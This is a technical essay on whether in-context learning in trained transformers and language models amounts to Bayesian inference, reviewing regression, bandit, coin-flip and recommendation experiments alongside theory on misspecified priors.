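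Evidence of gradient descent or TD errors inside a network therefore doesn't refute the claim that the network predicts as a Bayesian would. It does count against the further claim that the network runs no learning algorithm. In the coin case, the running average already makes that further claim doubtful.

The two accounts must make different predictions when a task lies outside the support of the training distribution. Suppose all training tasks have the form y = wx plus noise of variance 0.25, with w equal to either −1 or 1. The test task has w = 0.4, and the average y in ten examples with x = 1 is 0.4. For an exact Bayesian with the training prior, each example multiplies the odds in favour of w = 1 by about 25 on average. After ten examples the odds are nearly 10^14 to one, so the predicted slope is 1, and more data only makes this learner more certain of that wrong slope. Ridge regression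 with a standard normal prior predicts a slope of 0.39 and gets closer to 0.4 with every further example.

### Few training tasks and many

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. Each task was a set of eight coefficients, drawn once from a standard normal distribution. They trained a transformer on M such tasks, with fresh inputs and noise for every sequence of 16 examples, then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

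They compared it with two Bayesian predictors. One assumes that only the M training tasks exist. Its estimate of the coefficients is

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)²/2σ²),

which is an average of the training tasks weighted by how well each fits the examples. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal if the coefficients can take any value with normal probabilities.

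With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the predictor that knew only the training tasks. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones, as the Bayesian account predicts. With more training tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than that predictor.

Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences per task eventually made the transformer more like the predictor limited to the training tasks. Above it, more sequences made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though this left its training loss higher than it needed to be. Too little exposure to each task does not explain this, because with 500,000 training steps of 256 sequences each, the network saw each of 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times.

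The network might have stored only approximate versions of the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the first predictor's prior with a small normal distribution centred on it, and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor. They also tested the transformer on tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, it did no better than the predictor limited to those tasks, but with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

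They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the training distribution contains only the training tasks. A Bayesian with that distribution as its prior would give any new set of coefficients zero probability. The transformer did not, and it succeeded on new tasks only because its predictions differed from those that minimise training loss.

But ridge regression is itself Bayesian inference under a standard normal prior, the distribution the experimenters drew the tasks from. The transformer can therefore count as Bayesian with a broader prior than its training set. When Raventós and colleagues instead drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the transformer learned the optimal predictor for that distribution. This supports the Bayesian interpretation, because a network that ran the same algorithm on every regression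 problem would not have adapted to the distribution of its tasks.

The threshold rose only moderately with problem size, to about 2^15 tasks for 16 coefficients and 2^16 for 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities grows exponentially. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold. In a smaller transformer, adding layers or widening them raised the threshold. Both effects suggest that a network is more likely to generalise if it cannot easily store the individual tasks.

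### Weighing a list of tasks against a general rule

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this observation into a formula. A list of 32,768 training tasks contains 262,144 coefficients, while the normal distribution they were drawn from can be described in one line. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training favours simple predictors at first and shifts to complicated ones only with enough evidence. On this view, Bayesian inference happens at two levels, over tasks within a context and over predictors during training.

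There are two predictors in their account. The memorising predictor M has the list of training tasks as its prior, and the generalising predictor G has the distribution behind them. The network's output is a weighted average of the two. After N training steps, the log odds of the weights are

log(weight of M / weight of G) = c N^(1−a) ΔL − (K_M^b − K_G^b) log 2.

ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, where M's is nearly always lower. K_M and K_G are the predictors' complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software. K_M grows with the number of tasks. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the outputs of trained networks.

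Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the loss term grows, and the network eventually switches to memorising if there are not too many tasks. This explains why networks in earlier experiments learned to solve new tasks and then lost that ability. The formula also implies that the time until the switch grows faster than the complexity term. If a were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term with ΔL unchanged would quadruple the training time before the switch.

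The researchers tested the formula on transformers trained on three kinds of problem, which were predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, linear regression, and classifying noisy items. They fitted the formula's constants on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then checked its predictions on others. Across 72 comparisons, each with 11 training runs, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the regression networks' outputs and agreed with 92 per cent of the classifications. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. Larger networks had a smaller fitted penalty on complexity and memorised more, which is consistent with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in larger models.

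Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not just whether it is. A network above the threshold is not optimal for its training loss, but it may be close to optimal for a learner that is biased toward simple predictors and learns slowly from evidence.

They also claim to refute Raventós and colleagues on whether the threshold is permanent. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks kept moving towards the memorising predictor on a scale of relative distance. A network can move towards M on this scale while getting closer to G. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart. If a network's distance from G falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and its distance from M falls from 0.90 to 0.70, its position on the relative scale moves towards M, from 0.25 to 0.325. Wurgaft and colleagues report this pattern themselves,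 so their data agree with Raventós and colleagues' observation that networks above the threshold keep approaching ridge regression. The claim that those networks would turn back after much longer training is an extrapolation. Task numbers of 256 and 512 are also far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured, although the noise and the context length were different.

### Whether the account can still fail

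If we can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, the Bayesian account may be impossible to refute. In its most general form the claim is empty, because any predictor is Bayesian under a prior that gives probability one to a single "task", a source that produces data exactly as the predictor expects.

The claim that a network performs Bayesian inference rules out more behaviour once the set of possible tasks is specified. For example, a running average that starts at 1/2 and always corrects half of each error gives heads a probability of 0.375 after a head and then a tail, but 0.625 after a tail and then a head. Every prior over coins with a fixed chance of heads gives the same prediction for both orders, so no such prior can produce this behaviour. The order tests of Chen and colleagues work in the same way, without assuming a particular prior. The networks failed them, though on very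 unusual contexts.

Wurgaft and colleagues claim much more than that some prior exists. They specify both priors in advance and estimate the complexities independently of the networks' behaviour. Their formula has only three constants to fit for a whole set of training runs, so it could easily have failed, and in a few places it did. It implies that a network should eventually memorise completely if that lowers the loss, but networks trained with a constant learning rate levelled off before that point. Lowering the learning rate during training helped in some runs. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

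In three of the classification settings, the networks memorised small numbers of items although the formula predicted no strong preference for doing so. To account for this, the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five in those settings only. If every mismatch allowed such an after-the-fact correction, the complexity measure would no longer constrain the formula's predictions. Without its fitted exponents, the formula also predicts much faster memorisation and a much sharper penalty on complexity than the networks show, so an ordinary Bayesian learner with the same two predictors would be a poor model of training.

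The account is also vulnerable in its choice of predictors. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained transformers on a task that a network can solve using either its context or information stored in its weights. Training eventually produced an unexpected strategy that combined the two. Researchers can add such a hybrid to the list of predictors, but each predictor they add after seeing the result makes a good fit less impressive.

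The tests also leave out most of the cases where Bayesian inference and a general update rule would disagree. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and checked their formula on sequences from the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues used new tasks, but drew them from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so an ideal Bayesian with that distribution as its prior would solve them just as well as a network running gradient descent. A task with a curved relation between x and y would be a harder test of what the network had learned, because neither the list of training tasks nor the normal distribution contains such a task.

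## Reward structures the training tasks did not contain

The Bayesian account's predictions for an unfamiliar reward rule depend on how probable the new task and its results were under the training distribution. If the task was rare in training, the agent should still learn it, but more slowly. If the task was absent but its results could have come from training tasks, the agent should settle on the training task that fits them best, and more data will only make it more confident in that wrong task. If no training task could have produced the results, Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its network generalises.

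### Tasks that were rare in training

The regret bound of Lee and colleagues covers rare tasks through its constant C, the largest ratio between a task's probability at test time and its probability in training. (For a continuous range of tasks, C compares probability densities.) The proof starts from a known bound on the average regret of posterior sampling over the training tasks. No task is more than C times as likely at test time as in training, so

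average regret on test tasks ≤ C × average regret on training tasks.

The bound on regret therefore grows in proportion to C, which usually greatly overstates how much a task's rarity in training increases regret. In the bandit with two linked tasks, for example, the arms give rewards with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). If only one training task in a thousand was (0.1, 0.9), and the agent now always faces that one, C is 1,000.

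A posterior sampler starts with odds of 999 to one against the true task. Each pull of either arm moves the log-odds towards the truth by an average of 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76, so the odds are roughly even after four pulls. The sampler's expected regret is 3.8 however long the game lasts, compared with 0.7 if the two tasks had been equally common in training. Raising C from 2 to 1,000 therefore increases the regret only fivefold, and making the task another thousand times rarer would add only about 3.1.

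The published bound is loose because it replaces the average regret on the training tasks with a worst-case rate that holds for any training distribution, not because of the inequality itself. That average is only 0.0075 here, because the agent nearly always starts with the right guess, and a thousand times that is 7.5.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask how much a wrong prior can cost in a short game. They measure the error in the prior by its total variation distance ε from the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

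2 × H² × ε × B

less than Thompson sampling with the right one. Here H is the number of rounds and B is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two arms.

The bound comes from considering when the two samplers first act differently. In each round, the wrong prior changes the choice of arm with probability at most 2ε on average. Over H rounds, the probability that the two samplers' records diverge is therefore at most 2Hε. A divergence can reduce the total reward by at most BH, so the expected loss is at most 2εBH². With ten rounds, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 2 out of a possible 10. With 50 rounds and the same B and ε, it is 50, the largest possible loss.

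The quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, because some pairs of priors produce a loss of about H²ε/2 when there are many more arms than rounds. In very long games, however, a sampler only needs to give the true task a small positive probability, which Simchowitz and colleagues call a "grain of truth", because the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. If every test task lies outside the training support, ε is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

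They also simulated a bandit with six arms and ten rounds, in which the arms' mean rewards were correlated in two groups of three. A Thompson sampler that assumed independent arms soon fell behind samplers that had estimated the prior from earlier episodes. Estimating the correlations as well as the means helped further, though it could take many episodes. (The comparison flatters the estimators somewhat, since it uses the best length of exploration phase for each point on the curve.)

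Even a large prior probability on the true task doesn't help if the agent's actions never produce evidence for it. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this for some pricing problems. They consider a network trained to predict the best price under squared error. Ideally, it learns to charge the posterior mean of that price.

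For example, suppose a seller faces one of two equally likely markets. At price p, average sales are 5.6 − 0.7p in one market and 3.6 − 0.3p in the other. The best prices are 4 and 6, so the network charges their average, 5. At that price, average sales are 2.1 units in both markets. If the random variation in sales is also the same, the seller can't learn which market it faces and charges 5 forever. Average revenue per round is then 0.7 below the best possible in the first market and 0.3 below in the second.

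None of the networks in the paper's experiments got stuck like this. Wang, Pan and colleagues suggest that small errors in a network's output act as exploration. In the example, any price slightly above or below 5 gives different average sales in the two markets, so the seller can start to tell the markets apart.

### When the nearest training task is the wrong one

If the true task has zero prior probability, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves the classical result that, with enough data, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

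For a finite list of tasks, the reason is simple. Write Q for the true distribution of an observation and P_i for the distribution that task i predicts. Each observation x adds ln(P_i(x)/P_j(x)) to the log-odds of task i against task j. On average, this is

KL(Q‖P_j) − KL(Q‖P_i).

If task i is nearer to the truth, the average is positive and the odds in its favour grow exponentially. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version in which the weight on any set of worse candidates shrinks roughly like e^(−nρ) after n observations, where ρ is the gap between the smallest divergence in that set and the smallest overall. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many unknown quantities, such as an unknown curve.

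In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a learner tosses a fair coin but believes that its chance of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The posterior settles on 0.6. The natural log of the odds of 0.6 against 0.3, the next-best value, grows by 0.067 per toss on average, so after 100 tosses those odds are typically about 800 to one.

Berk also found that the posterior need not settle. If a learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads for a fair coin, the two fit equally well, and each toss moves the log-odds up or down by ln 3 with equal probability. The learner will keep swinging between near certainty of 0.25 and near certainty of 0.75 forever. An exact Bayesian agent trained only on arms with reward probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9 would do the same if it kept pulling an arm with a reward probability of 0.5.

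### An agent that chooses its own evidence

In Berk's theorem, the learner has no influence on the data. A bandit player chooses which arm to observe, so a wrong belief can lead to pulls that seem to confirm it.

Suppose an agent is trained equally often on two tasks, with reward probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and then meets a new task with probabilities (0.8, 0.9), where arm two is better by 0.1. A reward from arm one multiplies the odds of the first training task by nine, and a failure divides them by nine. Since arm one gives a reward 80 per cent of the time, each pull of it adds 0.6 ln 9, or about 1.3, to the log-odds of the first task on average. Each pull of arm two subtracts 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.8, on average, so pulling whichever arm the agent prefers tends to strengthen that preference.

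The chance of ending up on the wrong arm can be calculated exactly, because each pull moves the log-odds up or down by ln 9. A posterior sampler settles permanently on arm one, the wrong arm, in 40 per cent of games. The figure is 66 per cent if it pulls arm one first and 15 per cent if it pulls arm two first. A Bayes-optimal agent does no better. Under its prior both arms are equally informative, so it pulls the one more likely to be good, and after starting with arm one it stays there in 69 per cent of games.

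An agent that settles on arm one loses 0.1 a round for the rest of the game. It believes that arm two gives a reward only 10 per cent of the time and never pulls it often enough to learn otherwise. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's actions are best given its belief, and its belief is the best available fit to the data those actions produce. Settling on arm two is also an equilibrium here, so which one the agent reaches depends on luck in the first few pulls.

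The agent expects about 90 rewards per 100 pulls of arm one but gets about 80. If the arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time, a total of 80 or fewer would occur only about once in 500 runs of 100 pulls. A statistician would start to doubt the model, but Bayes' rule only compares the two training tasks with each other, and (0.1, 0.9) fits these results much worse.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner doesn't get stuck this way. It keeps a separate average reward for each arm and adds a bonus such as √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. An arm's bonus keeps growing while the learner pulls other arms, so the learner eventually returns to every arm. The table gives the regret on the (0.8, 0.9) task. The UCB figures are approximations that ignore the noise in the averages.

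| Rounds | Posterior sampler stuck on arm one | Posterior sampler, average over all games | UCB learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 90 |

The UCB learner's advantage appears only in long games, because distinguishing 0.8 from 0.9 takes many pulls. It also does worse on the tasks that the Bayesian agent trained on. Over 1,000 rounds of (0.9, 0.1), it loses about 13, compared with 0.7 for the posterior sampler.

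The same Bayesian agent would probably have chosen correctly from a record of random pulls. If a record has equal numbers of pulls from each arm, the evidence from arm two outweighs that from arm one. After 200 such pulls, the agent prefers arm two about 97 per cent of the time. A network can therefore do well on a new task offline, where someone else collected the data, and badly when it plays the same task online.

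Balanced data don't always help, because Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a task predicts the rewards, regardless of which arm is better in that task. Suppose the two arms had reward probabilities (0.5, 0.4) in the first training task and (0.9, 0.95) in the second, and have (0.6, 0.7) in the new task. The total divergence for one pull of each arm is 0.20 for the first training task and 0.64 for the second. The agent therefore settles on the first task and pulls arm one, although arm two is better in the new task.

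### Results that no training task could produce

Suppose every training task gave a reward of either 0 or 1, and the new task gives 5. This result has zero likelihood under every training task, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues let the posterior be any distribution here and suggest returning to the prior as a default. A trained network needn't follow that convention. It might treat the 5 as five successes, as one success, or as noise. The training loss would be the same in all three cases, because contexts with zero probability in training don't contribute to it.

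The noise in Lee and colleagues' basic bandits is Gaussian, so any reward is possible, but a reward of 10 is at least 30 standard deviations from every mean. An exact Bayesian could still update on such a reward. But because nothing like it appeared in training, the network's response is as unconstrained as if the reward had been impossible.

Minimising the training loss exactly may not determine how a model behaves on new tasks. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a transformer trained to estimate how much reward a fixed policy will earn. They prove that one of the global minimisers of the training loss can enable temporal-difference learning in context. This makes it less surprising that training sometimes produces such a network. But the proof doesn't rule out other global minimisers that generalise differently.

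### What trained networks do with new rewards

Lee and colleagues tested their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on several kinds of task it had not been trained on. In one test, they changed the noise in the rewards of five-armed bandits, and DPT's regret after 500 pulls was about as robust to the change as Thompson sampling's. In another, they replaced the Gaussian rewards with rewards of 0 or 1, and DPT still performed well offline and online.

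An exact Bayesian with DPT's training prior should also pass these tests, so they fit the Bayesian account even though no training task had those reward distributions. When the model assumes Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the rewards favor whichever of two possible means for an arm has the smaller total squared distance from them. In the long run, that is the one nearer the true mean, whatever the actual noise distribution.

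The wrong noise model affects only how quickly the agent becomes confident. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 instead of the 0.3 used in training, the agent gives each reward four times the correct weight. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance is at most 0.25, compared with 0.09 in training, so the weight is at most 2.8 times the correct value. The extra weight can cause some early mistakes but doesn't by itself pull the estimates towards a wrong mean. A real network might still have failed, because Chen and colleagues found that networks of this kind also react to the spread of an arm's rewards.

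The navigation results are harder to reconcile with the training prior. Lee and colleagues used 80 squares of a 100-square room as goals in training and kept the other 20 for testing. The agent earned 1 for each step it spent on the goal and 0 elsewhere, over 100 steps. Given a record of random movement with an average return of 1.1, DPT earned an average of 61.5 on the held-out goals. If the record contained a visit to the goal, DPT took a direct path there. An agent that knew the goal's location would earn about 92 on average, but random records with so few steps on the goal will often contain no visit to it.

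DPT did about as well on the held-out goals as on the training goals, including when it explored the room itself. An exact Bayesian agent that knew only the 80 training goals would assign zero probability to a reward on any of the other 20 squares, so it would never deliberately search them for one.

The network had therefore generalised beyond its training tasks, as regression transformers do when trained on enough different tasks. One can describe it as performing Bayesian inference with a prior over all 100 squares, or as having learned to move to wherever the record shows a reward. The experiment can't distinguish between these descriptions. Every training and test task also gives the same form of reward, 1 on a single square. A room with two goals of different value, or with a penalty on one square, would be a much harder test.

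In a similar experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the goal in one corner but shuffled, for each task, which of the five actions moved the agent in which direction. On 20 shuffles held out from training, DPT needed only 100 random steps to match the optimal return of 83. After enough steps, the record is inconsistent with every shuffle used in training, so this result also could not be achieved by inference from the literal training prior. A network can succeed by learning what each action does separately, without having seen the whole combination, but the reward rule was the same in every task.

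Wang, Pan and colleagues also tested their transformers on new tasks in bandits with 20 arms, linear bandits, pricing, and the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how much stock to order before knowing the demand. Over 100 rounds, the transformers had lower regret than the standard algorithms in all four. The test tasks came from the same continuous distribution as the training tasks, so each was new with probability one. For the Bayesian account this is the easy case, with C equal to 1, although Wang, Pan and colleagues describe it as a fair and possibly more challenging test. As they note, the transformers had learned the prior, which the standard algorithms lacked at the start. The transformers also explored less, which helps in short games.

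Their work shows another way a network can receive unfamiliar data. In training, a fixed policy usually collects the contexts, but in use the network collects its own, so the contexts can differ from those in training even when the tasks are the same. This difference does not affect the ideal network. To help real networks, Wang, Pan and colleagues trained for 50 rounds in the usual way, then for 80 more in which two thirds of the contexts came from the current version of the network. This improved the results, which suggests that ordinary training had left the network short of the ideal on contexts it produced itself.

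### Explaining generalisation beyond the training tasks

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early agents trained on reward did well only on tasks similar to those in training. It suggests that these networks may have identified the task and then matched it to something like its nearest neighbour in training, which is close to what Berk's theorem predicts for an exact Bayesian. The survey reports stronger generalisation in more recent work and attributes it to networks that run more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms in the forward pass.

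*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same explanation as a hypothesis, which is more accurate because a Bayesian agent with a broader prior would also succeed on the new tasks. It also warns that researchers have overlooked the safety of this generalisation. This concern applies under either explanation, since an agent that adapts well to a new reward rule will pursue whatever that rule rewards.

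How far a network can generalise may also depend on whether rewards mean the same thing in every task. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* that in-context reinforcement learning requires this consistency and that it is hard to guarantee in practice. If one designer marks success with 1 and another with 100, a network trained on the first scale may misinterpret the second. Their method replaces the numerical rewards in the context with comparisons that show which of two actions, or two whole attempts, was better. Rescaling the rewards does not change these comparisons.

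In bandits, navigation and simulated robot control, their networks performed comparably to networks trained with full reward information. But their setup assumes that test tasks come from the training distribution, so this result doesn't show how either kind of network would handle a new reward rule.

The (0.8, 0.9) bandit would be a more direct test. In 2016, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained networks on (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which gave them exactly the prior in the example. If such a network acts as the Bayes-optimal agent for those two tasks, it should stay on arm one in about two thirds of the games it starts there, and that fraction should not fall in longer games. A network that estimated each arm separately and kept exploring would find arm two in nearly every game that was long enough.

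## Language models and the prior they take from text

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the training tasks, so they knew which prior the Bayesian account assigns to the network. Nobody knows the prior for a language model. It is trained on documents, and the hidden task behind a document is everything that shaped its wording, such as the subject, the genre, the author and what the author knew. Xie and colleagues modelled these hidden tasks as a handful of artificial concepts. No one can list the concepts behind the text of the internet or give their probabilities, so no one can compute the exact posterior and compare a model with it. Researchers instead test properties that hold for many priors, or use problems in which the evidence soon outweighs any reasonable prior.

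### What documents teach about actions

A prior over documents can differ from a prior over the things the documents describe. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had several open-weight models complete 50 differently worded prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads, some of them strongly. This is a poor belief about coins, but the models were trained to predict text, and favouring heads may predict text about coins well if writers mention heads more often than tails.

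Documents also record the actions of people who knew more than they wrote down. A mechanic's report may name the part that needed replacing but omit the tests that pointed to it. A model that predicts such reports well will name a likely part without requesting tests. Like the network trained on expert records, a model that then acts on its prediction can treat its own guess as evidence.

After training on text, developers usually train a language model further on rewards, which may come from human ratings or from automatic checks. A common method maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the text-trained model. If the text-trained model gives output y the probability p(y), and R(y) is the reward for y, the best policy is

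q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the text-trained model as the prior. But the exponential measures what the developers want rather than how well y fits the evidence, so q is no longer a belief about how the text continues.

Reward training can also change how much a model explores. In the bandit where arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B pays either 1 (in 30 per cent of tasks) or nothing (in the rest), suppose the text-trained model pulls A throughout with probability 0.7, and otherwise tries B first and then keeps the better arm. With β = 1, reward training on ten-round games raises the probability of trying B from 0.3 to 0.48. Training on 100-round games raises it to nearly 1, and training on three-round games lowers it slightly, to 0.29.

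### Coin flips

Gupta and colleagues also stated the coin's bias in the prompt. The base models, which were trained only to predict text, mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, did better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0 or 100 per cent.

Examples of actual flips had more effect. As few as three brought the predictions clearly closer to the true chance of heads, though a gap remained even after 100. In one family of models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did not use the flips better, and the largest did somewhat worse.

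To see how the models weigh old flips against new ones, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared each model with a discounted version of the Bayesian coin predictor. At every flip, this predictor multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a number γ and then adds the new flip. With γ = 1, it is the exact predictor for a coin whose chance of heads is fixed. With a smaller γ, older flips gradually lose weight, and in a long record the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the prediction.

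| Model | Best-fitting γ, base version | Weight of latest flip | Best-fitting γ, instruction-tuned version | Weight of latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.47 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 0.31 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 0.91 | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues describe the models' discounting of earlier flips as slight. They conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most errors come from bad priors, but their results support this for only some of the models. Some forgetting is appropriate because the coin changes during the sequence, and a discounted predictor has the smallest squared error on such a sequence when the discount factor γ is about 0.9. The base version of Llama and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral have values close to this.

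At γ = 0.47, however, each flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Starting from a uniform prior, the predictor gives heads a probability of 19 per cent after heads, heads, tails, tails, and 81 per cent after the same flips in reverse. No prior over coins with a fixed bias can produce this difference.

A year earlier, Falck, Wang and Holmes reached the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), using an earlier version of the drift test that Chen and colleagues ran on small transformers. They had each model extend a record of data with its own predictions. Their motivating example is a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a language model to fill in the other 50 results and the predictions drift, the completed data in effect contain made-up evidence about the drug.

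In the coin test, the record contained 50 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Most models passed when they added 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures became more frequent when they added 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on normally distributed numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on records that described in words whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

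The long continuations are the weakest part of the evidence, as Falck and colleagues partly acknowledge. If a model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of slipping into another kind of text, it will slip at least once in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step continuations. The failures on short continuations are harder to explain this way.

A Bayesian with a prior over documents could fail this test, but that probably doesn't explain the models' failures. The test requires the model to predict the next flip and a later flip with the same probability, which is correct only if the order of the flips carries no information. Text also contains patterns, so after heads, tails, heads, tails, a Bayesian who suspects alternation will expect heads next and tails after that, and will fail. However, 50 irregular flips rule out most simple patterns. The choice of prior over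 the coin's bias also made almost no difference to the range of results that counted as a pass.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the drift test on coins can miss the kind of forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found. A predictor that discounts older flips does not drift. If it gives heads a probability of 0.6 and draws the next flip with that probability, its average prediction afterwards is still 0.6. It can therefore pass the test even though its predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips.

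A predictor that eventually forgets old flips as fast as it sees new ones should fail a test of uncertainty, because its uncertainty stops shrinking. Falck and colleagues measured how uncertainty falls as the record gets longer. It fell more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 than in a Bayesian predictor, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. The review *Everything Is Prediction* summarizes the evidence as showing that real language models pass these tests only partially.

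### Inferring what a traveller wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires harder inference than predicting coin flips, which takes little more than counting. A language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals the right choice. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. This is few enough to compute the exact posterior, as the paper's Bayesian Assistant does, starting with all users equally likely.

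Guessing is right 33 per cent of the time. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58 per cent after one round to 81 per cent after five. Over the same rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 per cent and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40 to 42, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37. Human participants, who saw only 48 of the users, improved from 39 to 47 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds, did not help much.

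Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. A prior learned from text could produce that assumption in the first round. But if the prior gave other kinds of traveller a reasonable probability, the user's choices should soon correct the assumption, and several models hardly changed after seeing those choices. This is evidence of weak updating as well as a bad prior.

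Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on records of five-round conversations, ten for each user. The assistant in the records was either an oracle that always chose the right flight or the Bayesian Assistant, which often chose the wrong one in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
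|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The researchers attribute this result to the model learning to stay uncertain from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. In theory, training on the oracle's answers should also work, because Lee and colleagues showed that a network with unlimited data learns the posterior probability of each label, even if every label comes from someone who knows the answer. With limited data, the Bayesian Assistant's choices are easier to learn because they depend only on the context, whereas the oracle's also depend on a preference that the context may not yet reveal. The oracle's records also never contain a wrong recommendation followed by a correction, a sequence the model will encounter constantly in use.

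The trained models also improved on hotel recommendations and shopping for real products. These improvements matter more for the Bayesian account than the gain on flights, where training had covered all 624 users.

### Bandits in words

In a text bandit, the prompt describes the arms and lists the results so far, and the model names its next choice. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) and *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time did not explore reliably. The best prompt in the first study replaced the list of pulls with each arm's average reward. Such a summary does part of the inference for the model, as do the running totals of heads and tails in some *BayesBench* (2026) prompts.

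Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied how language models fail to explore. They ran three sizes of Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 64 bandits for 50 pulls each. With ten arms and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms and the larger two tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent. The models rarely tried a new arm after the first ten pulls, and mostly repeated the best one they had found.

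The researchers also gave the models records of random play in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so only 14 per cent of the time and usually took the action with the best results so far. In a separate analysis, 87 per cent of the models' written explanations were correct, but after a correct explanation the models still took the greedy action 64 per cent of the time. Training on reward increased exploration, but not to the optimal level.

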